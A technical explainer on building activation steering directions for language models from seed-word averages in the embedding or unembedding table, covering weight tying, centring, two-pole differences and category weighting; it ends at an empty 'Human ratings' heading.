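# Building steering directions from a language model's embedding table

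## What are steering directions and embedding tables?

A steering direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that an engineer adds to a language model's internal activations while the model generates text. This pushes the output towards a concept, such as positive sentiment or the topic of weddings, without retraining the model. Researchers usually compute the direction from texts that show the concept and texts that don't. An engineer can also build one without these texts, and with less computation, from the model's embedding table, a matrix that holds one vector for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The direction is then the average of the vectors for a handful of words that stand for the concept.

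Whether that shortcut works depends on what the vectors in the table are and how they relate to the activations that steering changes. The easiest way to see both is to follow a single word through a model.

### From word to score

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. Before a transformer processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (common words, fragments of rare words, and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers have separate tokens for "love", "Love" and "love" with a space in front of it, because these are different strings.

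The model uses the token's number to look up a row of the embedding table. That row is the input vector of "love", and it is the same in every text, whether a sonnet or a tennis score. In Qwen's Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), the table has 248,320 rows, some of them padding, and each row has 2,560 numbers. That comes to about 636 million parameters in a model of roughly four billion.

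Each layer then computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there:

$$h_0 = e_{\text{love}}, \qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell$$

Here $e_{\text{love}}$ is the row from the embedding table, $\Delta_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ at this position, and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector at this position after layer $\ell$. The running sum is called the residual stream. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards an organisation's values, describes it as the representation that the model uses to choose the next token. Editing it therefore changes what the model does. Part of each update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, so the hidden state at "love" soon also depends on "They" and, in a longer text, on whether the subject is tennis.

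After the last layer $L$ comes the unembedding table, which also has one vector $u_w$ for each token $w$. The model multiplies the last hidden state with each of these vectors, number by number, and adds up the products:

$$z_w = u_w \cdot h_L$$

The score $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$. Most models rescale $h_L$ before computing the logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model uses these to draw its next token.

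The hidden state at "love" yields scores for the token after "love", perhaps "the" or "each". The model uses the unembedding vector of "love" to score "love" itself one position earlier, at "They". So the embedding row of "love" has to be useful as input to the layers above it, while the unembedding vector has to separate contexts in which "love" comes next from contexts in which it doesn't.

### One table or two

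Both tables hold one vector of the same width for each token, so a designer can use a single matrix for both, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to two 2017 papers, which found that it saved parameters in an older kind of network and improved its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The saving matters most in small models. The two separate tables in the research model Pythia 70M hold over 73% of its parameters; at 2.8 billion parameters, the share is about 9%.

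Small models therefore tend to tie the two tables and large ones tend not to. One exception is the 31B version of Gemma 4, Google DeepMind's open-weight model. The documentation of fairseq2, a software library from Meta's researchers, lists this version as tied, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) counts 1.41 billion embedding parameters in it. Qwen3.5 follows the rule, since Qwen marks the 4B model's output layer as tied to the token embedding, while the 9B model has two tables. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a paper on a more compact kind of embedding table, gives more examples.

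| Family | One shared table (tied) | Two tables (untied) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 9B | Qwen |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B | – | fairseq2 |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3 | *Kronecker Embeddings*; Lopardo and colleagues |
| OLMo | OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B (July 2024), OLMo 2, OLMo 3 | Lopardo and colleagues |
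| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek-V3 | Lopardo and colleagues |

Tying changes what a lookup returns, because in an untied model a token's input and output vectors are nearly unrelated. Lopardo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean was 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, about what random vectors of the same width would give. *Representational Capacity* (2026), a study of how many features fit into a model's vectors, also finds the input and output vectors largely perpendicular in several untied models.

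In a tied model, one matrix serves as both the embedding table and the unembedding table, and it tends to be more like an unembedding table. Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied OLMo-1B with its untied sibling. Separate training runs produce different coordinates, so they first fitted the linear map that best aligned one table with the other. The tied matrix then had a mean cosine similarity of 0.719 with the sibling's unembedding table and 0.525 with its embedding table. They explain this by the corrections the matrix receives early in training, which are much larger through the output layer than through the input. The "embedding table" of a tied model such as Gemma is therefore probably closer to an unembedding table, and a word-list result from a tied model may not hold for an untied one.

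The two smallest Gemma 4 models also have extra embeddings that feed each layer separately. In E2B, these contain 2.34 billion parameters, compared with 400 million in the main table. The residual stream starts from the main table's embeddings.

### Adding a direction

Steering changes the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the steering direction and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the concept and a negative one pushes away from it. All later layers compute their updates from $h'$ instead of $h$, so a small shift in the middle of the network can have large effects at the end. Steering doesn't change the model's weights.

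An engineer still has to choose the layer, the token positions and the strength. Reported strengths mean little without the length of $v$, because doubling that length has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. A strength of 2 can be a small change in one paper but would overwhelm the hidden state in another. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tried multipliers between 0.5 and 3 and left difference-in-means directions at their natural length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each direction to length 1, then multiplies it by a fraction of the length of the hidden state it will change.

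### The usual recipe

The simplest way to get $v$ from text uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model and subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" at one layer from those for "Love". When they added a multiple of that difference to the hidden states of the prompt "I hate you because", the continuation changed from abuse to a declaration of love.

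One pair of prompts is a thin basis, since whatever is peculiar to those two prompts goes into the vector as well. Most later work averages over many contrast pairs, matched texts that differ in whether they show the concept. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls this the simpler and well-supported choice among the established recipes. In the notation of *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), lightly trimmed, with $x_i^+$ for the text in pair $i$ that shows the concept and $x_i^-$ for its partner, the direction is

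$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right)$$

Each text contributes the hidden state at a single position, often its last token, as in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025). The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, which is why the method is called difference in means. Pairing the texts differently would therefore give the same $v$. Pairing helps only because it keeps the two sets of texts alike in everything except the concept.

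Im and Li give a reason to prefer this recipe. Suppose we want a single vector that, when added to the hidden state of each text without the concept, brings it as close as possible to the hidden state of its partner. If we measure closeness by average squared distance, the best vector is the difference in means, because an average minimises squared error. This result applies only to distances between hidden states for the given pairs, and doesn't show what the model will write after steering.

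### What the texts cost

Someone has to write the pairs of texts, generate them with another model and check them, or label existing texts. The engineer must then run every text through the model and record its hidden states. Preparing the texts is easy for sentiment, because there are many labelled reviews, but it may take most of the effort for a concept that nobody has labelled or in a language with few texts.

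A subtler cost comes from the averaging. Write the difference within pair $i$ as $c + n_i$, where $c$ is the part due to the concept and $n_i$ is everything else that separates the two texts. The difference in means is then

$$v = c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i$$

The other differences between the paired texts cancel out as the number of pairs grows if they are random, but not if they are systematic. For example, polite texts may be longer than rude ones, or texts about honesty may come from court reports while their partners come from fiction. The format can also introduce a systematic difference. Im and Li describe contrast pairs that consist of the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. If the wanted answer were always "A", the direction would partly represent "A and not B", so the letters have to be balanced across the two sets.

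*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures the problem on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, by deliberately introducing a nuisance topic and checking how closely each steering vector aligns with that topic's direction.

### Words in place of texts

A list of seed words, the words that stand for the concept, is appealing by comparison because it takes minutes to write and anyone can read it and object to an entry. Since the entries are single words, paragraph length, layout and storyline can't affect the average. Looking them up in the table also takes very little computation. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) read the embedding table of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 directly from the weight files without loading the rest of the model.

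With word lists, the natural way to build a sentiment direction is still a difference in means, the average over positive words minus the average over negative ones. The engineer no longer needs labelled text, but the lists still depend on human judgement. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) takes its two lists from the NRC-VAD lexicon, in which people have rated words from 0 to 1 for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal and dominance. Words with a valence above 0.8 form the positive list and words below 0.2 form the negative one, with entries from eleven languages in the multilingual version. The same ratings can be reused for any model.

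"The vector of a word" is ambiguous, however, and papers on word lists differ in which vector they mean.

- **The embedding table.** *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering a model towards particular words, builds one of its directions this way, as the input vector of a target word minus the mean input vector of one or more source words. If a word has several tokens, it averages their rows.
- **The unembedding table.** *Emo-H2A* (2026), which drives a robot's face from a language model's hidden states, has axes for valence, arousal and dominance that come from lists of opposed pole words. It checks those axes by projecting the unembedding vectors of other words onto them and comparing the scores with the NRC-VAD ratings.
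- **Hidden states.** An engineer can also run each seed word through the model, alone or inside a sentence, and record the hidden state at some layer. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector of Turner and colleagues is of this kind, with a list of one word at each pole.

The two table lookups give the same vector in a tied model but nearly perpendicular vectors in an untied one. Hidden states differ from both vectors because, by the middle of the network, the layers have added a lot to the input row.

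How much the model's layers add to the embedding rows depends on the property. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations* compared embedding rows with hidden states, using 205,200 stories about different emotions. For each emotion, it averaged the rows of the tokens in the stories, without running any layer, and compared the result with the average hidden state at layer 31 of 46. The rows already contained much of the structure. The averages for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, and the rows also carried much of the ordering from unpleasant to pleasant. Another of the measured correlations was only 0.179 in the embedding rows but reached 0.668 at layer 31. These are averages over whole stories, so they are weaker evidence about single seed words than about the table in general, but they show that a table lookup can capture one aspect of a concept well and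 miss another almost entirely.

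## How does a list of seed words become a direction?

The arithmetic is older than today's language models. In the 2010s, researchers worked with static word embeddings, tables that hold one fixed vector per word and have no network on top of them. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learned these vectors from which words occur near one another in large collections of text. Averages and differences of the vectors turned out to carry meaning, and the recipe for a word-list direction takes most of its steps from that work:

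1. Choose the embedding table or the unembedding table.
2. Find the tokens of each seed word and settle on one vector per word.
3. Scale these vectors to the same length, or leave them as they are.
4. Average them. The result is the centroid of the list.
5. Subtract a baseline, which is either the mean of the whole table or the centroid of a second list with the opposite meaning.
6. Scale the result to length 1.

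With $P$ for the list of seed words, $e_w$ for the vector of word $w$ and $b$ for the baseline, this comes to

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{w \in P} e_w - b, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Every seed word has equal weight here, although an engineer can give some more weight. Most of the potential problems are in steps 2 and 5.

### Which table

A tied model uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so there is only one table to use. In an untied model, the unembedding table is more directly linked to the output. Adding $\alpha u_w$ to the last hidden state, where $u_w$ is the unembedding row for $w$, raises the logit of $w$ by $\alpha \lVert u_w \rVert^2$, ignoring the rescaling that most models do first. Adding the embedding row for $w$ isn't guaranteed to raise that logit, because in an untied model the embedding table affects the logits only through the layers.

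Han, Xu and colleagues also work on the output side in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*. They found that linearly transforming the output embeddings is equivalent to steering the style of the text. But they learn that transformation, using parameters equal to 0.2% of the model's size for each style, so their result doesn't show that a plain average of rows would work.

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) use the embedding table. They point out that directions are easier to interpret when each vector belongs to one token. The unembedding table has the same advantage.

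### From words to rows

A static table normally has one row for "joy", but a language model's table may have four, because capitals and leading spaces make separate tokens. The lower-case version with a leading space is the one used in the middle of an English sentence, so it's a sensible default. An engineer who wants to include all the variants should average the rows for each word before averaging across words. Otherwise a word with four rows has four times the influence of a word with one.

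Inflected forms raise the same problem. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018), which presents a method for scoring words between two opposites, takes a list of ten positive words for Twitter from earlier work. Three of the ten are "love", "loved" and "loves", so forms of one verb make up 30% of the average. This weighting may suit Twitter, but it is easy to introduce by accident.

The simplest way to handle seed words that the tokenizer splits is to drop them, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with 59 of the 360 words in their study. Each remaining vector then represents a whole word, but tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones, so dropping split words skews the list towards common words. In a language for which the tokenizer has few whole words, few seed words may remain.

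Another way to handle a seed word that the tokenizer splits is to average the rows of its pieces, as *AutoLexSteer* does. But the pieces are also used outside that word. If a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", the row for "happy" makes up half of the average, which pulls this negative seed towards the positive list.

Hidden states avoid this problem because the layers have already combined the word's pieces. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its axes between opposites from hidden states. Hidden states and table rows shouldn't be averaged together, though, so every seed vector would have to be a hidden state. It's often easier to replace a split word with a synonym that has its own row. Either way, it helps to print each seed's tokens before averaging.

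### What the average contains

Take an invented table with three numbers per row. The seed words are "joy" (1, 3, 0), "delight" (2, 3, 1) and "happy" (1, 3, −1), and the mean of all rows in the table is (0, 3, 0). The centroid of the seeds is

$$\frac{(1,3,0) + (2,3,1) + (1,3,-1)}{3} = (1.33,\ 3,\ 0)$$

The centroid of the three joy seeds has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the table mean. Most of its length comes from the second coordinate, which is 3 for all three seeds and averages 3 over the whole table, so the centroid mostly encodes what tokens have in common rather than joy. Subtracting the table mean, known as centring, leaves (1.33, 0, 0), the part that sets the joy words apart.

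Real static embeddings have the same problem. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the word vectors in each of several sets share a large common vector, between a sixth and a half as long as the average word vector. In GloVe, for example, its length was 3.15, against an average of 8.30.

Averaging the seed words makes the shared part a larger fraction of the result. The shared part is the same in every word, so averaging leaves it unchanged, while the individual parts partly cancel. Suppose the shared vector is a third as long as each word's vector and perpendicular to the rest of it. The cosine similarity with the table mean is then 0.33 for a single word and 0.85 for the centroid of 20 words that otherwise have nothing in common. Good seed words do have something else in common, so the real figure would be lower. But the centroid still gets closer to the mean as the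 list becomes longer and more varied, and a list of every token would give exactly the mean.

An uncentred direction can still rank words well, so the missing centring is easy to overlook when checking a direction. In the invented example, the raw centroid gives "joy" a score (the dot product) of 10.33, "delight" 11.67 and an exactly average token 9. After centring, the scores are 1.33, 2.67 and 0. Every score has dropped by 9 and the ranking is the same. Static embeddings were mostly used to rank and compare words, so an uncentred average could work reasonably well for them. In steering, the engineer adds the vector itself to the hidden state, so a push of 1.33 towards joy would come with a push of 3 along the mean embedding, which favours no particular word. If that extra push harms the text, the engineer has to lower the strength, which also weakens the push towards joy.

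Centring goes wrong if the engineer scales the seed vectors to equal length but subtracts a mean computed from unscaled vectors. Scaling the three seed rows to length 1 and averaging them gives roughly (0.4, 0.9, 0). Subtracting the original table mean from that gives (0.4, −2.1, 0), which points almost directly away from the shared vector and has little to do with joy. The mean has to come from vectors on the same scale, and it is safest to subtract it from each row before scaling.

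Whether to scale at all matters less. Without scaling, a longer vector has more influence on the centroid, whatever the reason for its length. In the example, "delight" contributes half of the centred result because its first coordinate is 2 and the others' are 1. Scaling the centred rows to length 1 would change the average to (0.87, 0, −0.09), which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the unscaled version. The effect could be larger with real rows, and comparing the two versions takes seconds.

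It also matters which rows are averaged to get the mean. Some rows may be only padding, and a multilingual model's table also includes fragments of program code and many scripts. A list of English emotion words differs from the mean of the whole table not only because the words are about emotion, but also because they are English and ordinary. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), a study of how tokens group together in embedding tables, filters the table before analysing it. For English seed words, the average of a few thousand common English words is probably a better baseline than the mean of the whole table.

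### Why one list tends to give a topic

Centring removes what the seeds share with all tokens but leaves what they share with one another, which may be a topic more than an opinion about it. For example, "good" and "bad" can both follow "The film was", and much the same text can follow either word. A program that learns vectors from context is therefore likely to place the two close together.

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* describes a well-known puzzle in which the vectors of opposite words often have a high cosine similarity and fall into the same cluster. "Hot" and "cold" are both about temperature and differ only in which end of the scale they name.

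In another invented example, the first coordinate after centring measures how much a word belongs to talk about quality, and the second measures how favourable it is. "Good" is (3, 1) and "bad" is (3, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. With "good" alone as the direction, "good" scores 10 and "bad" scores 8. Steering along it would push the model towards discussing quality, and only slightly towards praise. Subtracting "bad" from "good" gives the direction (0, 2), which has no quality component, so "good" now scores 2 and "bad" scores −2.

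A second pole also makes centring unnecessary. If $\bar P$ and $\bar N$ are the centroids of the two lists and $\mu$ is the table mean, then

$$(\bar P - \mu) - (\bar N - \mu) = \bar P - \bar N$$

and the mean drops out whatever its size. Mu and Viswanath's results fit this. They subtracted the common vector from all words, along with a few directions in which the vectors varied most. On tests that compare sentences by averaging their word vectors, this improved results by 4% on average over 21 datasets. On analogy puzzles, which rely on differences between word vectors, the gain was only 0.4%. Mu and Viswanath suggest that the subtraction in those puzzles had already cancelled part of what they were removing.

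But subtraction cancels only what the two lists share equally. Mu and Viswanath also found that the strongest directions of variation in static embeddings largely track word frequency. If the positive list contains everyday words like "good" and "nice" and the negative list contains rare words like "abhorrent", the difference will partly reflect frequency. The easiest way to guard against this is to match the two lists for frequency.

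The second pole can be a set of related words instead of an antonym. For "bank", *AutoLexSteer* uses a baseline of words such as "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage". Subtracting the table mean from "bank" would leave mostly finance, whereas subtracting these neighbours removes much of the finance and leaves what distinguishes a bank from a treasury. The baseline therefore determines what the direction means as much as the seeds do.

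One list of seed words can be the right choice for a topic. Weddings, for example, have no opposite, and subtracting a second list of related words would remove the shared subject matter you want the model to write about. A reasonable start is the seeds' centroid minus the mean of the embedding table, or minus the mean of ordinary words. Leaving out the second list is likely to be a mistake for sentiment, politeness or anything else with two ends.

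### The record of one-pole averages

A successful method seems to contradict this. In *Dictionaries and distributions*, Garten, Hoover and colleagues (2018) wanted to measure psychological concepts in texts too short for counting words from a list. They averaged the static vectors of the words on the list, scaled the result to length 1, and compared it with the average vector of the text. They called the word-list average, which has one pole and no baseline, a distributed dictionary representation.

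They tested it by training a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews in a set of 2,000 film reviews. Counting words from LIWC, a widely used set of psychological word lists, gave an F1 score of 0.658. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive calls that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Averaging the vectors of the words in the same lists raised the score to 0.697 with vectors from film reviews and 0.707 with vectors from Google News. Two four-word lists, "great", "loved", "amazing" and "incredible" against "hated", "horrible", "crap" and "awful", scored higher, with 0.763 using the film-review vectors and 0.734 using the Google News vectors.

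The classifier, however, received two numbers for each review, its similarity to the positive average and its similarity to the negative one, so it could learn, in effect, to subtract one from the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a handful of words can stand for a concept, but it gives little evidence that one list without a baseline makes a good steering direction. The paper's own examples show that a single word's vector can lie close to that of its opposite, as "disrespect" was among the nearest neighbours of "respect" in the Wikipedia vectors.

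The study also shows that the results depend heavily on the embedding table. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, where editors are supposed to keep their opinions out, neither the long nor the short lists did significantly better than counting words. A researcher using static embeddings can switch to another table, but someone steering a language model has to use the one that model learned.

### Combining two lists

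An engineer with two lists of seed words can build a direction by subtracting one list's average embedding from the other's, or by pairing words across the lists and subtracting within each pair. Researchers have combined the pairs in different ways.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction to measure and remove stereotypes in word2vec vectors from Google News. The difference between just one pair of vectors, "she" and "he", already gave a usable axis. Occupations' scores on this axis had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the number of people who considered the occupation stereotypically female or male.

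A single pair gives a noisy direction because words have other meanings. "Man" can also be an exclamation, a verb or a word for humanity, and "grandfather" can be a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" therefore uses ten pairs, such as "she"/"he" and "Mary"/"John", and computes the first principal component of their differences, which is the direction that accounts for the largest share of their variation. This component explains most of the variation, far more than the first component of ten random vectors would, so the differences share one strong direction even though they aren't parallel.

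The position of a single word can tell us little. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that both "male" and "female" lay on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further along it, so only the difference between the two words pointed the expected way. They guess that phrases such as "male nurse" put "male" on the female side.

*SemAxis* (An et al.) uses the same arithmetic as a two-pole steering direction, without principal components: it averages the word vectors in each list and subtracts one average from the other. It builds 732 axes this way from pairs of antonyms and tests the method on sentiment. On standard English words, lists of ten positive and ten negative words reached an AUC of 92.2, slightly better than three more complicated methods. AUC is the percentage chance that a random positive word scores above a random negative one, so guessing would give 50.

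With one word at each pole, the average over 100 pairs fell to 78.2. "Good" and "bad" reached 92.4, but "happy" and "evil" reached only 67.2, perhaps because one is a mood and the other a moral judgement. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each word raised the average to 80.6 and the worst case to above 71, so neighbours improve a poorly chosen pair only slightly. Adding neighbours is riskier with a one-pole list, since the neighbours of "good" may well include "bad".

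Kozlowski and colleagues carried the paired version over to language models, with one change. They scale each difference to length 1 before averaging, so that a pair whose words lie far apart doesn't dominate:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+ - a_j^- \rVert}$$

Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the embedding rows of the two words in pair $j$, and $N$ is 10.

| Method | Seeds | From seed vectors to direction |
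|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Ten pairs | First principal component of the pair differences |
| Garten and colleagues | One list | Average, scaled to length 1 |
| An and colleagues | Two lists | Average of one minus average of the other |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Ten pairs | Average of pair differences, each scaled to length 1 |
| *AutoLexSteer* | One target word, one or more related words | Target minus average of the related words, scaled to length 1 |

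A principal component has no built-in sign, so anyone who steers with one has to check which way it points. Otherwise, they may make the text gloomier when they meant to make it more cheerful. The averages don't have this problem as long as the lists aren't swapped.

### What changes in a language model's table

Static word vectors were made to be used directly, and people judged them by how well they captured word meaning. The rows of a language model's embedding table are inputs to later layers, which could in principle do all the interpretation. So it wasn't obvious that the arithmetic used on static vectors would recover any meaning from these rows.

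Kozlowski and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3, with 28 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. They scored 301 words by the cosine similarity between each word's row and each direction, and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. They were moderately weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The embedding tables therefore do contain these directions, but some match human ratings much less closely than others. These correlations also don't show what happens when a direction is added to a hidden state.

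For static embeddings, Mu and Viswanath recommend removing the strongest directions of variation, about one for every hundred dimensions, which would be about 25 in a table 2,560 wide. This advice may not carry over to language models, which they didn't test. Kozlowski and colleagues tried a more drastic correction called whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. It lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. They argue that related scales overlap in people's minds, and that whitening removes this overlap. Their result doesn't rule out the milder correction, but an engineer should compare the direction with and without it before relying on it. Subtracting the mean is a safer default, and with two poles it happens automatically when one pole is subtracted from the other.

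The last step, scaling the finished direction to length 1, makes steering strengths comparable. *AutoLexSteer* instead rescales its word-based direction to the length of the text-based one it is compared with, so that the same strength adds a vector of the same length. The original length is worth checking before it is discarded. In Kozlowski and colleagues' formula, ten pairs that all point the same way would give an average of length 1, while ten mutually perpendicular ones would give 0.32. A length near 0.32 means that the pairs have little in common, which scaling to 1 would hide.

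## How should categories of seed words be weighted?

Many concepts have several aspects, and it is natural to write a separate list of words for each. For a positive mood, an engineer might write one list about joy ("joy", "delight"), one about cheerfulness ("cheerful", "jolly") and one about calm ("calm", "serene"). Each list is a category with its own centroid, and the steering direction is a weighted sum of the centroids:

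$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the centroid of category $k$ after subtracting the baseline, and $w_k$ is its weight. If each category has its own list of opposites, $c_k$ is the difference between the two centroids.

### Weights that nobody chose

An engineer who puts all the words into one list and averages them has already set weights. If there are 40 joy words and 10 calm words, the average is

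$$\frac{40\,c_{\text{joy}} + 10\,c_{\text{calm}}}{50} = 0.8\,c_{\text{joy}} + 0.2\,c_{\text{calm}}$$

The joy list is probably longer because more synonyms for joy came to mind, which is a poor reason to give joy four times the weight in the direction. Averaging within each category first, then across categories, avoids this.

Longer vectors also count for more. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, note that most methods for learning static embeddings give frequent words long vectors, so a category of everyday words can outweigh a category of rare ones.

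Even if all the word vectors have length 1, the centroids usually don't. For $n$ such vectors with an average cosine similarity of $\rho$ between different words, the centroid has length

$$\lVert c \rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With 20 words, the centroid's length is 0.72 if $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.38 if $\rho$ is 0.1, so a category of close synonyms would have nearly twice the influence of a looser one at the same nominal weight. Scaling each centroid to length 1 removes this difference. Below, $\hat c_k$ stands for the scaled centroid.

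Scaling up a short centroid also scales up its noise, and the centroid may be short because its words have little in common. Small categories are noisy too. *Emo-H2A* varied the number of pole words used to build its axes from 10 to 80 in six models. Agreement with human ratings was unstable with few pole words and levelled off at about 50. If one category has only ten words, it's better to find more words for it than to adjust its weight.

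### Categories that overlap

Equal weights can still count the same thing twice. Suppose the centroids for joy and cheerfulness have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while calm has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of them. (These numbers are invented.) With a weight of 1 for every category, the projections of the direction onto the three centroids are

$$\hat c_{\text{joy}} \cdot v = 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.9, \qquad \hat c_{\text{cheer}} \cdot v = 1.9, \qquad \hat c_{\text{calm}} \cdot v = 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2$$

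Joy and cheerfulness reinforce each other, so calm gets less of the push. To correct this, collect the cosine similarities in a matrix $G$, with $G_{jk} = \hat c_j \cdot \hat c_k$. The projections are then the entries of $Gw$, and setting them all to 1 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \approx (0.51,\ 0.51,\ 0.90)$$

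With equal weights, the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with joy and with cheerfulness but only 0.54 with calm. With the corrected weights, the similarity is 0.72 for all three. When all the corrected weights are positive, as they are here, no other direction has a higher minimum cosine similarity across the categories.

The corrected weights are close to the intuitive choice of treating joy and cheerfulness as one category and giving each half a share. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 produce projections of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1.

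Equal projections are the right aim if every category should be equally present and the categories overlap only because of how someone happened to divide up the words. If calm is only a marginal part of the intended mood, the uncorrected projections of 1.9 and 1.2 may be closer to what the engineer wants. The engineer can also choose other projections by replacing the 1s in the same equation with the desired values. But equal projections in the table don't guarantee equal effects on the output, because later layers may respond more strongly to one category than to another.

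The correction becomes unreliable when two centroids nearly coincide. If the cosine similarity of joy and cheerfulness rises to 0.98, and calm has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with joy and 0.2 with cheerfulness, the weights are 3.33 for joy, −2.50 for cheerfulness and 1.17 for calm. The projections are still equal, but the direction depends on a small difference between the joy and cheerfulness centroids, which could easily be noise with only a few dozen seed words. If calm's similarity with cheerfulness had also been 0.1, the weight for joy would have been 0.46.

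The usual warning sign is a high condition number for $G$, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. It is about 9 in the first example and about 137 in the second. There's no sharp limit, but a large negative weight on a category you want is a good reason to distrust the result. The simplest remedy is to merge the two categories. Another is to add a small number to the diagonal of $G$ before solving. Adding 0.1 in the second example changes the weights to 0.77, 0.08 and 0.83, with projections of 0.92, 0.99 and 0.92.

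The centroids must be centred before $G$ is computed. Otherwise, the vector that all tokens share raises every cosine similarity and makes unrelated categories look redundant.

For most word lists, a sensible default is to merge categories that nearly coincide, scale the remaining centroids to length 1 and weight them equally. Choosing more elaborate weights requires additional information.

The weights can come from the centroids themselves. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) computes a centroid for each of nine emotions from the hidden states of about 50 sentences per emotion, subtracts the mean of the nine, and takes the direction along which they vary most. This direction is a weighted sum of the nine centroids, with weights that add up to zero. The resulting valence axis had an AUC within 7 percentage points of that of trained classifiers. But when the axis was built from the nine emotion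 words instead of the sentences, its AUC on labelled film-review sentences was 50%, no better than guessing. Nine single words probably vary most in something other than valence, so this is a risky way to weight a short word list.

### Word frequency

Arora and colleagues wanted a vector for a whole sentence, and averaged its word vectors with the weight

$$w = \frac{a}{a + p(w)}$$

for each word, where $p(w)$ is the word's share of ordinary text and $a$ is a small constant. Suppose that "good" is one word in 2,000 and "delightful" one in 200,000. With $a = 0.001$, their weights are 0.67 and nearly 1. With $a = 0.0001$, they are 0.17 and 0.95. Arora and colleagues got their best results with values of $a$ between these two, and it hardly mattered whether the frequencies came from Wikipedia, political blogs or a crawl of the web.

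The method was tested on 22 datasets of human judgements of how similar two sentences are. With GloVe vectors, the weighting alone improved the results by about 5%. Removing the strongest direction shared by the sentence vectors improved them by 10%, and doing both improved them by 13%. Most of the gain therefore came from removing that direction, which is closely related to centring, and a careful engineer will already have centred the vectors.

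Evidence for this formula is mixed. Arora and colleagues found it somewhat better than inverse document frequency, an older weight based on how many documents contain a word. *Improving a tf-idf weighted document vector embedding* (2019) found it slightly but consistently worse. *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings* (2019) describes the method as effective but identifies several errors in its mathematical justification.

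The reasoning behind the formula also fits seed words poorly. In the model of text that Arora and colleagues use, a word can appear because it suits the topic or merely by chance, and frequent words appear by chance more often, which is a good reason to discount "the" in a sentence. But seed words are chosen deliberately, and discounting "good" in a sentiment list could remove one of the most useful words. Arora and colleagues had a similar problem with sentiment, where their method reached 82.2% accuracy and the best recurrent network reached 89.2%. They suspect one cause was the low weight on frequent words such as "not".

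### Human ratings

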